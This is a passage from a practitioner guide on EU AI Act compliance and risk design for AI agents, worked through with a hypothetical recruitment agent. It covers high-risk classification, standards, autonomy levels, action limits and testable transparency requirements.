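EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, covering governance, control over the life cycle, and documentation. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it deals with the organisation's processes, not with how the agent treats applicants, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything". The standards that deal with bias, oversight and security are still drafts, marked "prEN".

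The table gives the main duty in each article and matches it by subject to the drafts in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

| Article | Main duty | European standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | prEN 18228, in development |
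| 10, data | Use relevant, representative data and examine it for bias | prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on datasets, in development |
| 11, documentation | Write technical documentation before release and keep it current | No separate standard requested |
| 12, records | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | prEN 18229-1, in development |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers the information they need to understand and use the system | prEN 18229-2, in development |
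| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | prEN 18229-3, in development |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of all three | prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, in development |
| 17, quality management | Run a documented system for complying with the Act | EN 18286, cited in October 2026 |
| 50, transparency to the public | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-generated content | None requested, but a code of practice supports part of it |

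The Luxembourg sheet dates from July 2026, but the European Parliament's briefing confirms that everything except EN 18286 was still in development in October. The Commission asked for specifications on robustness, but none of the main drafts on the sheet has "robustness" in its title.

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, April and August 2025, and the next one is also tight. In late October 2025 they expected the enquiry on EN 18286 to open within weeks, and the Commission cited the standard just under a year later. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry about now to be cited by December 2027, which would leave providers no time to adapt their products. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt its own common specifications when standards are late or inadequate.

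A provider can use the drafts or an international standard in the meantime, but neither carries a presumption of conformity. For instance, the software company would have to explain how its tests for unequal treatment satisfy Article 10.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not replace EN 18286

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity either, because the European Commission has not cited that standard. The Commission says it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the Act.

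ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. A company that considered only its own legal bills and reputation would not conform. It is therefore too simple to say that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation while EN 18286 manages risk to people outside it.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ more in what the company may do once it has found a harm. Suppose the recruitment agent misreads foreign qualifications and wrongly rejects 200 of 10,000 applicants a year, and a repair would cost €50,000. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the software company must record the effect on applicants, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could decide, with reasons, to leave the fault alone. Under Article 9 of the Act, it must remove or reduce the risk through design as far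 as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The company would struggle to argue that a €50,000 repair is technically infeasible. EN 18286 is meant to give the company procedures for achieving the result the Act requires.

Article 17 also requires procedures that a company outside the EU might never need, such as a strategy for complying with the Act and a way to report serious incidents to European authorities. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its work, including assigned responsibilities, internal audits and document control, but it must compare that work with Article 17 and fill the gaps.

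EN 18286 is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, so it offers little to a deployer like the retailer. ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful for the retailer's own responsibilities.

### How the Act classifies an agent

Most of the duties in the table apply only to high-risk systems. The Act does not define an agent, so the provider first checks whether its product is an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An agent built on a language model clearly fits this description.

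An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as machinery, or a safety component of one, where the law requires an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement.

Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain that this purpose is found in the instructions for use, the sales material, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. For example, a vendor might sell an "assistant for every office task" and ban recruitment in its terms of service, but show the assistant shortlisting CVs in its sales video. Under the draft, the ban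 would not keep the product out of the high-risk category. An agent would also fall into that category if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when the agent can feasibly carry them out.

This approach suits agents because it is hard to tell from an agent's abilities how it will be used. The same model and tools could be used to book meeting rooms or reject job applicants. But it puts a heavy burden on providers of general-purpose agents, who must either state clear limits on the product's use in every document or accept the high-risk duties.

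The guidelines' focus on intended purpose suggests that a provider should also assess linked agents as a whole. If the software company sells the three-agent version of the recruitment agent as a product for selecting staff, that is the intended purpose of the three agents together, even though the booking agent on its own looks like a calendar tool. Splitting the work among them is therefore unlikely to reduce the company's duties.

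The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them. The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Until they appear, a provider that uses the May draft to classify its agent should record its reasons and plan to check them again.

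### Is the recruitment agent high-risk?

Yes. Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular to filter applications and evaluate candidates, and the recruitment agent does both.

*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a summary for employers, explains that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. The software company therefore cannot rule out that classification by pointing out that a recruiter approves every shortlist. If the recruiter sees only the agent's top five out of 140 applicants, the agent has already eliminated 96% of them.

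The Act has exceptions for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they carry out a narrow procedural task. A separate product that only booked interviews for candidates recruiters had already chosen would probably qualify. The recruitment agent does not, because the exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance at work is profiling.

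The software company, as provider, therefore has to meet Articles 9 to 15 and 17. The retailer has a deployer's duties under Article 26, such as using the agent according to its instructions, assigning competent people to oversee it and telling applicants that it is in use. But the retailer would take on the provider's duties if it sold or used the agent under its own name, substantially modified it, or gave another product a high-risk purpose. For example, if the retailer bought an ordinary scheduling agent and a manager instructed it to rank applicants as well, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system almost by accident, without writing any code.

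Article 50 applies regardless of the agent's risk category. If the agent emails candidates to arrange interviews, the software company has to design it so that the candidates know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The company may also have to mark the rejection letters as AI-generated in a form that software can detect.

### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

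| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate and child abuse material, and content marking for certain systems already on the market |
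| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The software company therefore has about a year before Articles 9 to 15 and 17 apply to its agent, but Article 50 already applies. Data protection and employment law also apply during the postponement, so discriminatory ranking is still unlawful.

Systems released before a cut-off date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The May draft gives that date as 2 August 2026, the original start of the high-risk rules, so providers should check it against the amended Act. The exemption is unlikely to protect an agent for long, since a new model or set of tools could count as a significant change.

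### Standards in other countries' laws

Texas gives standards a smaller role. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. The software company could use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to argue for this defence, although the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity in the EU.

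Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for the risk programmes of companies that use AI in employment decisions. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, so employers should check the current text before building a programme around it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classifies hiring as a "high-impact" use. The Act promotes standardisation, and under it companies should try to obtain verification or certification for high-impact systems. However, a certificate does not shift the burden of proof the way a cited standard does in the EU. If the retailer also recruited in Seoul and Texas, it could reuse the same risk assessments and test results but would need a separate legal argument for each place.

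## Listing what the agent may do and whom it could harm

Before a company can limit an agent, it needs to know what the agent can do. Nannini and colleagues regard an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's most basic compliance task. The design work starts with deciding whether to build an agent at all. The company then draws up the inventory, rates each action, sets limits and records who accepts the remaining risk.

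### Agent or fixed workflow?

In an agent, a language model chooses the next step, whereas in a fixed workflow a developer sets the order of the steps in advance. A fixed workflow may still call a language model within a step, for instance to extract qualifications from a CV. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only when the task needs decisions that depend on what happens along the way.

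The main reasons are predictability and cost. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which describes a system for assigning customs codes, cites practitioners who argue that workflows give more consistent results, are easier to debug and make costs easier to control, provided that the stages are stable and known in advance. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on automating IT operations, estimates that an agent-run process uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and is only about half deterministic. It estimates that a hybrid, in which fixed steps call a model only to interpret or classify something, uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and is about 90% deterministic. At those rates, processing 10,000 job applications would take 100 to 500 million tokens with the agent and a tenth of that with the hybrid.

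*Compiled AI* (2026) goes further and uses the model only to write a program, which then runs without it. In a comparison on 400 tasks, writing the program took 9,600 tokens and running it took none. This approach suits work that needs intelligence only at the design stage. It would not help when a candidate replies to an invitation with three questions and asks for a different date.

Situations like that are the reason for using agents. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a study of automation in healthcare, cites earlier research in which agents handled changes to web pages better than scripted software, which developers have to reconfigure when a page changes. The same review of earlier research warns that agents may need more computing power and cost more on large tasks.

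By these criteria, much of recruitment should be a workflow. Every application goes through the same comparison with the job requirements, and a rejection letter needs no planning. Arranging interviews is less predictable, so the sensible design is a hybrid. IMDA says most companies deploy hybrids. One of its case studies describes how Bank of Singapore drafts memos on the source of a client's wealth. Agents extract figures, write the draft and check it, but they start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and people make the decisions.

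### The recruitment agent in full

The retailer's agent follows the same pattern. Its figures are still assumptions: of the 10,000 applications a year, it shortlists 1,500 and proposes to reject the other 8,500. It uses an applicant database, a calendar and email. Each application gets its own run, which typically has 12 steps:

1. Plan the run.
2. Fetch the application from the database.
3. Fetch the job requirements from the database.
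4. Extract the candidate's qualifications and experience.
5. Score the candidate against the requirements.
6. Save the score and the reasons in the database.
7. Fetch the cut-off score that the recruiters have set.
8. Propose an interview or a rejection.
9. Look up free interview slots in the calendar, or the rejection template in the email system.
10. Write the invitation or the rejection.
11. Book the interview, which also sends the invitation, or deal with the rejection by email.
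12. Check the result and end the run.

Steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 11 are tool calls. The order is normally fixed, but the agent may depart from it when an attachment will not open or a candidate asks for another date. In the first design, the agent also sent the rejections itself and could search the web for information about candidates.

### Drawing up the inventory

The list of actions should start from the agent's tools, because a job description covers only what the developers want the agent to do. The calendar tool in step 11 can create entries, but it may also be able to move or delete them. If the agent's account has permission to do so, those actions belong on the list even if nobody plans to use them.

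For data flows, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through every workflow it could enter. The text of a CV is untrusted because it comes from a stranger. It enters the model in step 4, influences the score in step 5, appears in the saved reasons in step 6 and may turn up in an email in step 10. If the CV contains hidden instructions, they could take effect at any of those points. Tracing in the other direction, from the email back to the database, shows which personal details could leave the company.

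The list of connected systems should include those the agent reaches indirectly. Suppose the applicant database copies its scores every night to a talent pool that other branches of the retailer use. A wrong score would then follow the candidate to vacancies the agent never handled.

The agent could harm people other than the 10,000 applicants. It processes the details of referees named in CVs, who did not apply for anything. Interviewers may lose control of their calendars, and recruiters have to answer for decisions they did not make on their own. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023) notes that AI can introduce additional stakeholders, and recommends talking to those affected because they can point out risks to people who are unusual in the data. For example, a former soldier might see at once that the agent cannot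 properly score a military career, a problem the developers may never have considered.

### Rating each action

Four ratings cover most of what a designer needs to know about an action:

- **Severity:** how badly one wrong action could harm someone.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo it in time.
- **Reach:** how many people one fault could affect before somebody notices.
- **Autonomy:** how far the agent can go without a person.

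Several published methods rate whole agents instead. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve points, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the scale of potential harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, and only an agent with a 1 on every point counts as low-risk. A fully autonomous agent goes in the top tier whatever its scores. The method also calculates an average, but this never changes the tier. One of their examples, a decision-support agent, averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated data.

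This prevents eleven harmless features from hiding one dangerous one, but it gives little guidance on what to change. The recruitment agent handles regulated personal data, so it would stay in the top tier whether it sent 8,500 rejections or only drafted them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It places recruitment and other personnel work in the second highest of its four tiers, for "significant but recoverable" harm, and scheduling one tier lower. The recruitment agent does both kinds of work. It is also doubtful whether a wrong rejection is recoverable once the vacancy is filled.

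The scores depend heavily on who gives them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge and their own examples illustrate. Their scale assigns a 3 to full authority to execute transactions and a 1 to read-only or advisory access, yet they give a 1 to their example of a transaction agent, a type that makes purchases and payments. A 3 would have moved it from medium to high risk. All of their example agents are hypothetical, so the scores do not test whether a team would foresee the harms a real agent causes. Syed and colleagues say their severity ratings are their own judgements and have not been empirically validated. A simple precaution is for two people to rate the actions separately and discuss every difference.

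### Scales of autonomy

The first three ratings describe the possible harm, and a designer often can do little to change them. Autonomy is easier to change. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that it is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role, which IMDA adapted into four.

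| Level and user's role (Feng and colleagues) | What changes | Nearest level in Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans the work, and the agent helps on request | Agent proposes, human operates |
| 2, collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit the results or take over | Agent and human collaborate |
| 3, consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user may be unable to take over | No direct equivalent |
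| 4, approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Agent operates, human approves |
| 5, observer | The agent never asks, and the user can only read the logs or switch it off | Agent operates, human observes |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is easy to underestimate. A recruiter who disagrees with a score can change it at level 2, but at level 3 may have to ask the agent to reconsider and hope it interprets the objection correctly. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work and level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 outweigh the benefits in most cases, though an agent confined to a closed test environment may be an exception.

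Level numbers mean little without the name of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the levels after the AI's role. Its level 2, "consultant", is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas "consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale is level 3 and means a person whom the agent calls on. A contract that promised "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore describe either of two almost opposite products.

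The word "user" can also mislead, because Feng and colleagues apply it to whoever requests the agent's services, which may be another AI agent. At level 4, another agent could therefore approve every consequential action without a person seeing any of them. If the designer intends the approver to be a human, they should write that down.

To measure an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose running it on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise, testers repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it succeeds. A low result is hard to interpret because the agent may have stopped to ask as its designers required, or it may be too weak to work alone.

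### Setting the limits

Feng and colleagues rate whole agents, but a designer can apply their scale to each action. In the table, 3 is the worst score. The scores and the rule that links them to autonomy are assumptions. Under that rule, an action may run at up to level 5 if its highest score is 1, level 4 if it is 2, and level 2 if it is 3.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Autonomy: first design → final | Limit |
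|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read job requirements and cut-off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 → 5 | Read-only access |
| Read an application | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 → 4 | Only the current application, and the agent asks before opening unexpected attachments |
| Score a candidate | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 → 2 | Only listed requirements count, and recruiters can change any score |
| Book an interview | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 → 4 | New entries in reserved slots only, with no moving or deleting |
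| Reject a candidate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 → 1 | The agent saves a draft, and a recruiter decides and sends |
| Search the web for a candidate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 → none | Remove the tool |

Scoring and rejecting get a 3 for reach because the agent can repeat one misunderstanding across thousands of runs. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so they are unlikely to reveal the fault by complaining. Booking gets a 1 because a wrong appointment affects a few people, who soon notice it.

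The web search is the action to remove altogether, even though a recruiter might welcome it as a way to check candidates' claims. The agent would read pages that anyone can write, including the candidate, and any of them could contain hidden instructions. Every query would pass an applicant's name to an outside company. The results might be about a different person with the same name, or reveal a pregnancy or a religion that must not influence the score. Once the model has read such a page, nobody can be sure that the score is unaffected.

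Changing the agent's level of autonomy wouldn't solve these problems, because the harm comes from reading the pages. The agent also doesn't need the pages for its task, which is to compare an application with a list of requirements. If the retailer has to verify an accountant's licence, the software company can add a tool that sends a licence number to the professional register and gets back "valid" or "not valid".

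The other limits also take staff time. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each of the 8,500 draft rejections, the work takes about 283 hours a year. The retailer should know this before deciding whether to buy the agent. Software outside the model should enforce all the limits.

### What the two ISO standards ask

ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published in 2025, provides a structure for assessing how an AI system could affect people. It has two main clauses, one on the process and one on the documentation. The process starts with timing, scope and responsibilities, then sets thresholds for sensitive uses, followed by the assessment itself, its analysis, approval and later review. The documentation describes the system, its data and models, where it will operate, the people concerned, the benefits and harms, and the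 measures taken.

It also covers failures and foreseeable misuse. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the developer did not intend but that follows from the predictable behaviour of the intended users. An example would be a store manager running the recruitment agent on current employees to decide whom to dismiss. The draft allows a short preliminary assessment to find out whether a system needs a full one, which the recruitment agent clearly would.

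ISO/IEC 23894 is written from the organisation's point of view. It follows ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, which defines a risk as a positive or negative deviation from the organisation's objectives. The organisation defines the scope and criteria, identifies the risks, analyses them, compares them with the criteria, treats them, and monitors the results. Consultation and record-keeping take place at every step.

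The two standards therefore cover different aspects of the same fault. Suppose the agent scores part-time work as half the experience of full-time work. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 examines who has worked part-time, which will include many parents and people with disabilities, and how the lower score harms them. Risk management under ISO/IEC 23894 covers how likely the fault is, whether the retailer's criteria allow it and which treatment to choose. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42005, the findings about people are expected to feed into the organisation's wider risk assessment, so the impact assessment should come first.

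### Who accepts the remaining risk

IMDA warns that some risk will always remain, and leaves each organisation to decide whether it can tolerate that risk. Under ISO/IEC 23894, the governing body sets the overall risk appetite and delegates individual decisions to management. The pharmaceutical company MSD decides how much scrutiny an agent needs using its own five-level scale of agency, which takes into account permissions, human oversight and data. Agents at the lower levels go through a light procedure, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels also go to the company's enterprise architects for review and, where appropriate, testing.

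Suppose the agent's first design would wrongly reject 3% of the 8,500 unsuccessful applicants, or 255 people a year, and the limits reduce this to 1%, or 85 people. A useful record would include the figure of 85, the evidence for it, the limits it depends on, the name of the manager who accepts the risk and the date the acceptance expires. A later reader would learn almost nothing from "Residual risk: low". The number matters because the manager accepts the risk on behalf of 85 applicants who have no say in the decision.

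### Where assessments go wrong

ISO/IEC 23894 asks organisations to consider the whole system because tests of the model alone do not show the effect of an agent's permissions. Assessing only the model is a common shortcut, and the software company may be tempted to file the model supplier's good test results for accuracy and bias as its own assessment. Those results would be the same for the first and final designs of the recruitment agent, since both use the same model. The designs differ only in their permissions, which determine whether a wrong score ends up in a draft or in a candidate's inbox.

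People whom the agent affects only through a sub-agent are easy to miss. Suppose the recruitment agent asks a separate scheduling agent to find an interview slot, and the scheduling agent makes room by moving the interviewer's meeting with an employee who is returning from sick leave. That employee is not a job applicant, and an inventory of the recruitment agent's own tools would not show that the employee could be affected. The ban on moving calendar entries protects the employee only if it also applies to the scheduling agent.

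The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 suggests considering a single assessment for interconnected systems. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member. This is simple but can miss a harm that arises only when two agents, each harmless alone, work together. The surest method is to follow each request from agent to agent until it reaches a person or stops.

The third kind of failure occurs when the software company assesses the agent after settling its architecture, because acting on a finding then means redoing finished work. Suppose the developers used a single email account for invitations and rejections. To stop the agent from sending rejections, they would have to split the account and test both halves again, so a warning on the recruiter's screen would seem like a reasonable compromise. At the planning stage, they could have set the same limit by adding one line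 to the table. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 likewise recommends repeating the assessment before a later change takes effect, for example when the agent gets new data or a new group of users.

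## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

"The agent shall be transparent to applicants" is worded as a requirement but is still a principle. Two engineers could build quite different agents from it, and a tester would have no grounds for failing either. The limits in the previous section were easier to state because each concerned a single action, such as sending a rejection. Transparency affects many actions, and someone has to decide what it means for each one. IEEE 7000 offers a process for making these decisions, which also works for accountability, oversight, fairness and robustness.

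### IEEE 7000 step by step

ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 a year after its publication, as IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022). In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) give an insiders' account of how it works. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair.

The team first describes the context of use (clause 7): who will use the agent, whose data it processes, where the data goes and what those people expect to happen to it. Most of this is already in the inventory from the previous section. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, recommend that the description cover at least the direct suppliers, because a careless cloud provider can compromise privacy even in a carefully built system. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) warn that the standard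 is less usable for generic products with no definite context. The standard therefore suits the recruitment agent better than an assistant meant for every office task.

The team then asks the people affected, or their representatives, what is at stake (clause 8). Three questions come from moral philosophy. Applicants and recruiters might give answers like these:

| Question | Ethical theory | Possible answer |
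|---|---|---|
| What good and harm would the system do at scale? | Utilitarianism | One misread foreign degree could shut the same people out of every branch |
| How would long-term use change people's character? | Virtue ethics | Recruiters may lose patience with unusual careers |
| Which of your own principles should society preserve? | Duty ethics | Nobody should lose a job without being able to ask a person why |

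A fourth question covers the ethical tradition of the country where the system will run, if it has one that these theories miss.

A specialist called a Value Lead sorts the answers into core values, such as privacy, and value qualities, the forms a core value takes. In a case study with a telemedicine start-up, stakeholders named 214 possible harms and 253 possible benefits, while the company's business plan had listed 12 values. Grouping these 467 ideas into 14 core values took several days. The team also compares each group with the law and the philosophical literature, because stakeholders rarely think of everything. For example, patients may describe privacy as control, security and anonymity, but data protection law adds portability and data quality.

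Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. The standard gives seven criteria for the ranking, including whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether leaders can personally accept responsibility for the order. The ranking can change the whole product. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the telemedicine company to put knowledge first, which would have produced a platform where doctors helped each other with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first and chose a lean help desk that would refer any patient to a good specialist.

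A smaller project can narrow its scope before examining values. In *Welzijn.AI* (2025), a project on conversational AI for elderly care, participants each divided 100 imaginary dollars among several use cases, then examined the values only in the winning one. This saves time but would miss a serious harm in an unpopular use case. The session included caregivers, a geriatrics specialist and a computer scientist, but no older person.

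Under Clause 9, the team turns each value quality into an ethical value requirement, which may be technical or organisational. For example, informed consent is a quality of privacy, and its requirement could be that users can consent easily, using information that laypeople understand immediately. The team records each requirement in a numbered Value Register, with a threshold where possible.

In clause 10, the team identifies what could prevent it from meeting each requirement and chooses a control against each threat. These controls are the system requirements that engineers implement. If health or security is at stake, the team also rates the possible damage and the likelihood of each threat, and documents the remaining risk. Some controls need no software, such as employing enough staff to answer calls from the help button in a shop's app. Clause 11 covers how the team keeps stakeholders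 informed about these choices.

### Checklists and design patterns

The European expert group turned its seven requirements directly into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of questions that a company answers about its own system. *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) finds that such tools focus on identifying risks and remain high-level. For example, a company could truthfully answer that it informs applicants about its AI even if it hides the notice on page nine of its terms.

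A list may also steer people towards the values already on it. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of Vienna students who analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. The group that read a list of principles first named privacy as the main issue. The other group visited the shop instead and learned that customers cared most about getting help. This is weak evidence against lists, since the visit alone could explain the difference. Under IEEE 7000, the team consults the lists and the law after talking to people, and might well then rank privacy above helpfulness.

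Design-pattern catalogues start from solutions. A pattern is a reusable answer to a recurring problem, such as an approval step before an irreversible action, with notes on when to use it and its drawbacks. Engineers can use a pattern instead of inventing a control, but they still have to decide how strict the control should be. For example, the software for an approval step can be the same whether the recruiter has two minutes or two seconds to review each rejection.

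Di Scala and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary that would connect norms and components. An entry might record that a component that ranks items can harm fairness. So far they have only an initial design. Until such a vocabulary exists, a team can use IEEE 7000 to decide what matters, the European list to look for gaps, and patterns to find controls.

### Seven parts of a testable requirement

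The vague sentence about transparency includes at least two promises: applicants will know they are dealing with AI, and they can find out why they were unsuccessful. Each is written as a requirement in the table. All the figures are assumptions.

| Part | T1: notice | T2: reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The agent is about to email an applicant for the first time | A rejected applicant asks why |
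| Required or prevented behaviour | The opening lines disclose that an AI agent is writing and name a recruiter to contact | The reply names the job requirements that lowered the score most |
| Measure | Share of first emails with both items | Share of replies whose stated reason really affected the score |
| Threshold | 100% | At least 57 of 60 replies sampled each month (95%) |
| Evidence | The email tool's record of each check | The result for each sampled reply |
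| Owner | Product manager at the software company | Head of recruitment at the retailer |
| Response to failure | The tool holds the email and alerts a recruiter | Recruiters write the replies until the software company has fixed the fault |

A language model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with the score. To test T2, the tester therefore edits a copy of the application so that it meets the job requirement named in the reply, then runs the scoring again. If the score barely rises, the stated reason was wrong. The test covers only the agent's score. A recruiter who rejected the applicant for another reason has to give that reason instead.

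If one in ten of the 8,500 rejected applicants asks for a reason, the retailer sends about 71 replies a month, so a sample of 60 covers most of them. An agent that gives the right reason only 90% of the time would still meet the threshold of 57 out of 60 about one month in seven, assuming its errors are independent. The head of recruitment should therefore look at several months together before concluding that the explanations are good.

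A badly chosen measure can make a useless system look excellent. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as well by telling everyone they were healthy.

Developers may also pass a test without achieving its purpose. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that AI systems may follow a specification narrowly at the expense of the underlying requirement. For example, an email could pass T1 with its notice in pale grey type that applicants could easily miss. To catch this, the retailer could ask 20 applicants each quarter whether they had realised an AI agent was writing to them, and rewrite T1 if many had not.

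Compliance is harder to count when a requirement concerns people's conduct. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) rates stakeholder engagement on four levels, from engaging none of the relevant people to engaging representatives of every group. An assessor can check the lowest and highest levels against a list of stakeholders. The middle levels depend on words such as "some" and "most", so two assessors could disagree.

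### Where to enforce it, and how to trace it

Some requirements can stop a bad action before it happens, and others only let someone discover it later. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes four questions to tell them apart. Can software observe the event in time? Is the rule clear enough to automate? Can the software intervene early enough without defeating the task? If prevention fails, can someone reconstruct what happened from the records?

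T1 passes the first three, so the email tool can enforce it. Checking T2 takes a second scoring run and a tester's judgement, so a later audit is more practical. The ban on searching the web for applicants belongs in the design, because nobody can observe how a web page has influenced a score. A person still has to judge whether a rejection letter is respectful. Koch and Wellbrock built their test from 24 existing sources and illustrated it with a procurement agent, but ran no experiment to see whether it leads to better decisions.

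A traceability table connects each principle to the evidence:

| Principle | Clause | Requirement | Control | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | EU AI Act, Article 50 | T1: the first email discloses the AI agent and names a recruiter | The email tool blocks messages without both items | Try to send 50 emails with an item missing | Record of blocked emails |
| Transparency | ISO/IEC 42001, A.8 | T2: replies give the real reasons | The reply draws its reasons from the saved score | Edit and re-score 60 applications | Monthly test report |
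| Privacy | EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 5 (use only the personal data needed) | P1: the agent never searches the web for an applicant | The agent has no web tool | Instruct the agent to search for a test applicant | List of tools and test record |

Each requirement takes its subject from the clauses, but the retailer and the software company supplied the details. So meeting T2 would not prove conformity with ISO/IEC 42001.

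An auditor can read the rows from left to right to find a principle that has no test, and an engineer can read them from right to left to see what a change might break. If the software company replaces the email tool, for instance, it has to repeat the test for T1. Ferrario recommends standardised reports on such commitments so that people can compare versions of a system over time. Ferrario's scheme also combines the results into one overall level. This is convenient for monitoring, but good robustness scores could hide a failure of T1, so the separate rows should stay available.

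### When two values conflict

Complete records can help a rejected applicant prove what happened, but they also keep the applicant's life history on file. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a similar conflict in a factory, where a worker wants to be able to withdraw consent to monitoring and a manager wants to hold staff accountable for accidents. The paper proposes ranking the two values with the criteria from IEEE 7000, but leaves the procedure to future work.

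Spiekermann and Winkler also prefer ranking values to balancing them. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who thought values have a natural order. In the telemedicine case, they place respect between doctors above efficiency because respect is worth having for its own sake. The approach is less helpful when there are strong reasons to protect both values, as there are for accountability and privacy here. Even if everyone agreed that privacy came first, the retailer would not know how many months to keep a CV.

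The retailer can make more progress by asking what each value requires. Suppose it receives 40 complaints a year, 38 of them within six months of the decision. If it kept everything for three years, it would hold 30,000 people's applications at any time. If it kept only the final decisions, nobody could investigate a complaint. A third option is to keep the action log for three years but delete the application text after six months, unless a complaint is open. The retailer would then hold the text of about 5,000 applications, and part of the evidence would be missing for two complaints a year.

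The retailer first has to check that the law allows these periods. It then documents its choice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
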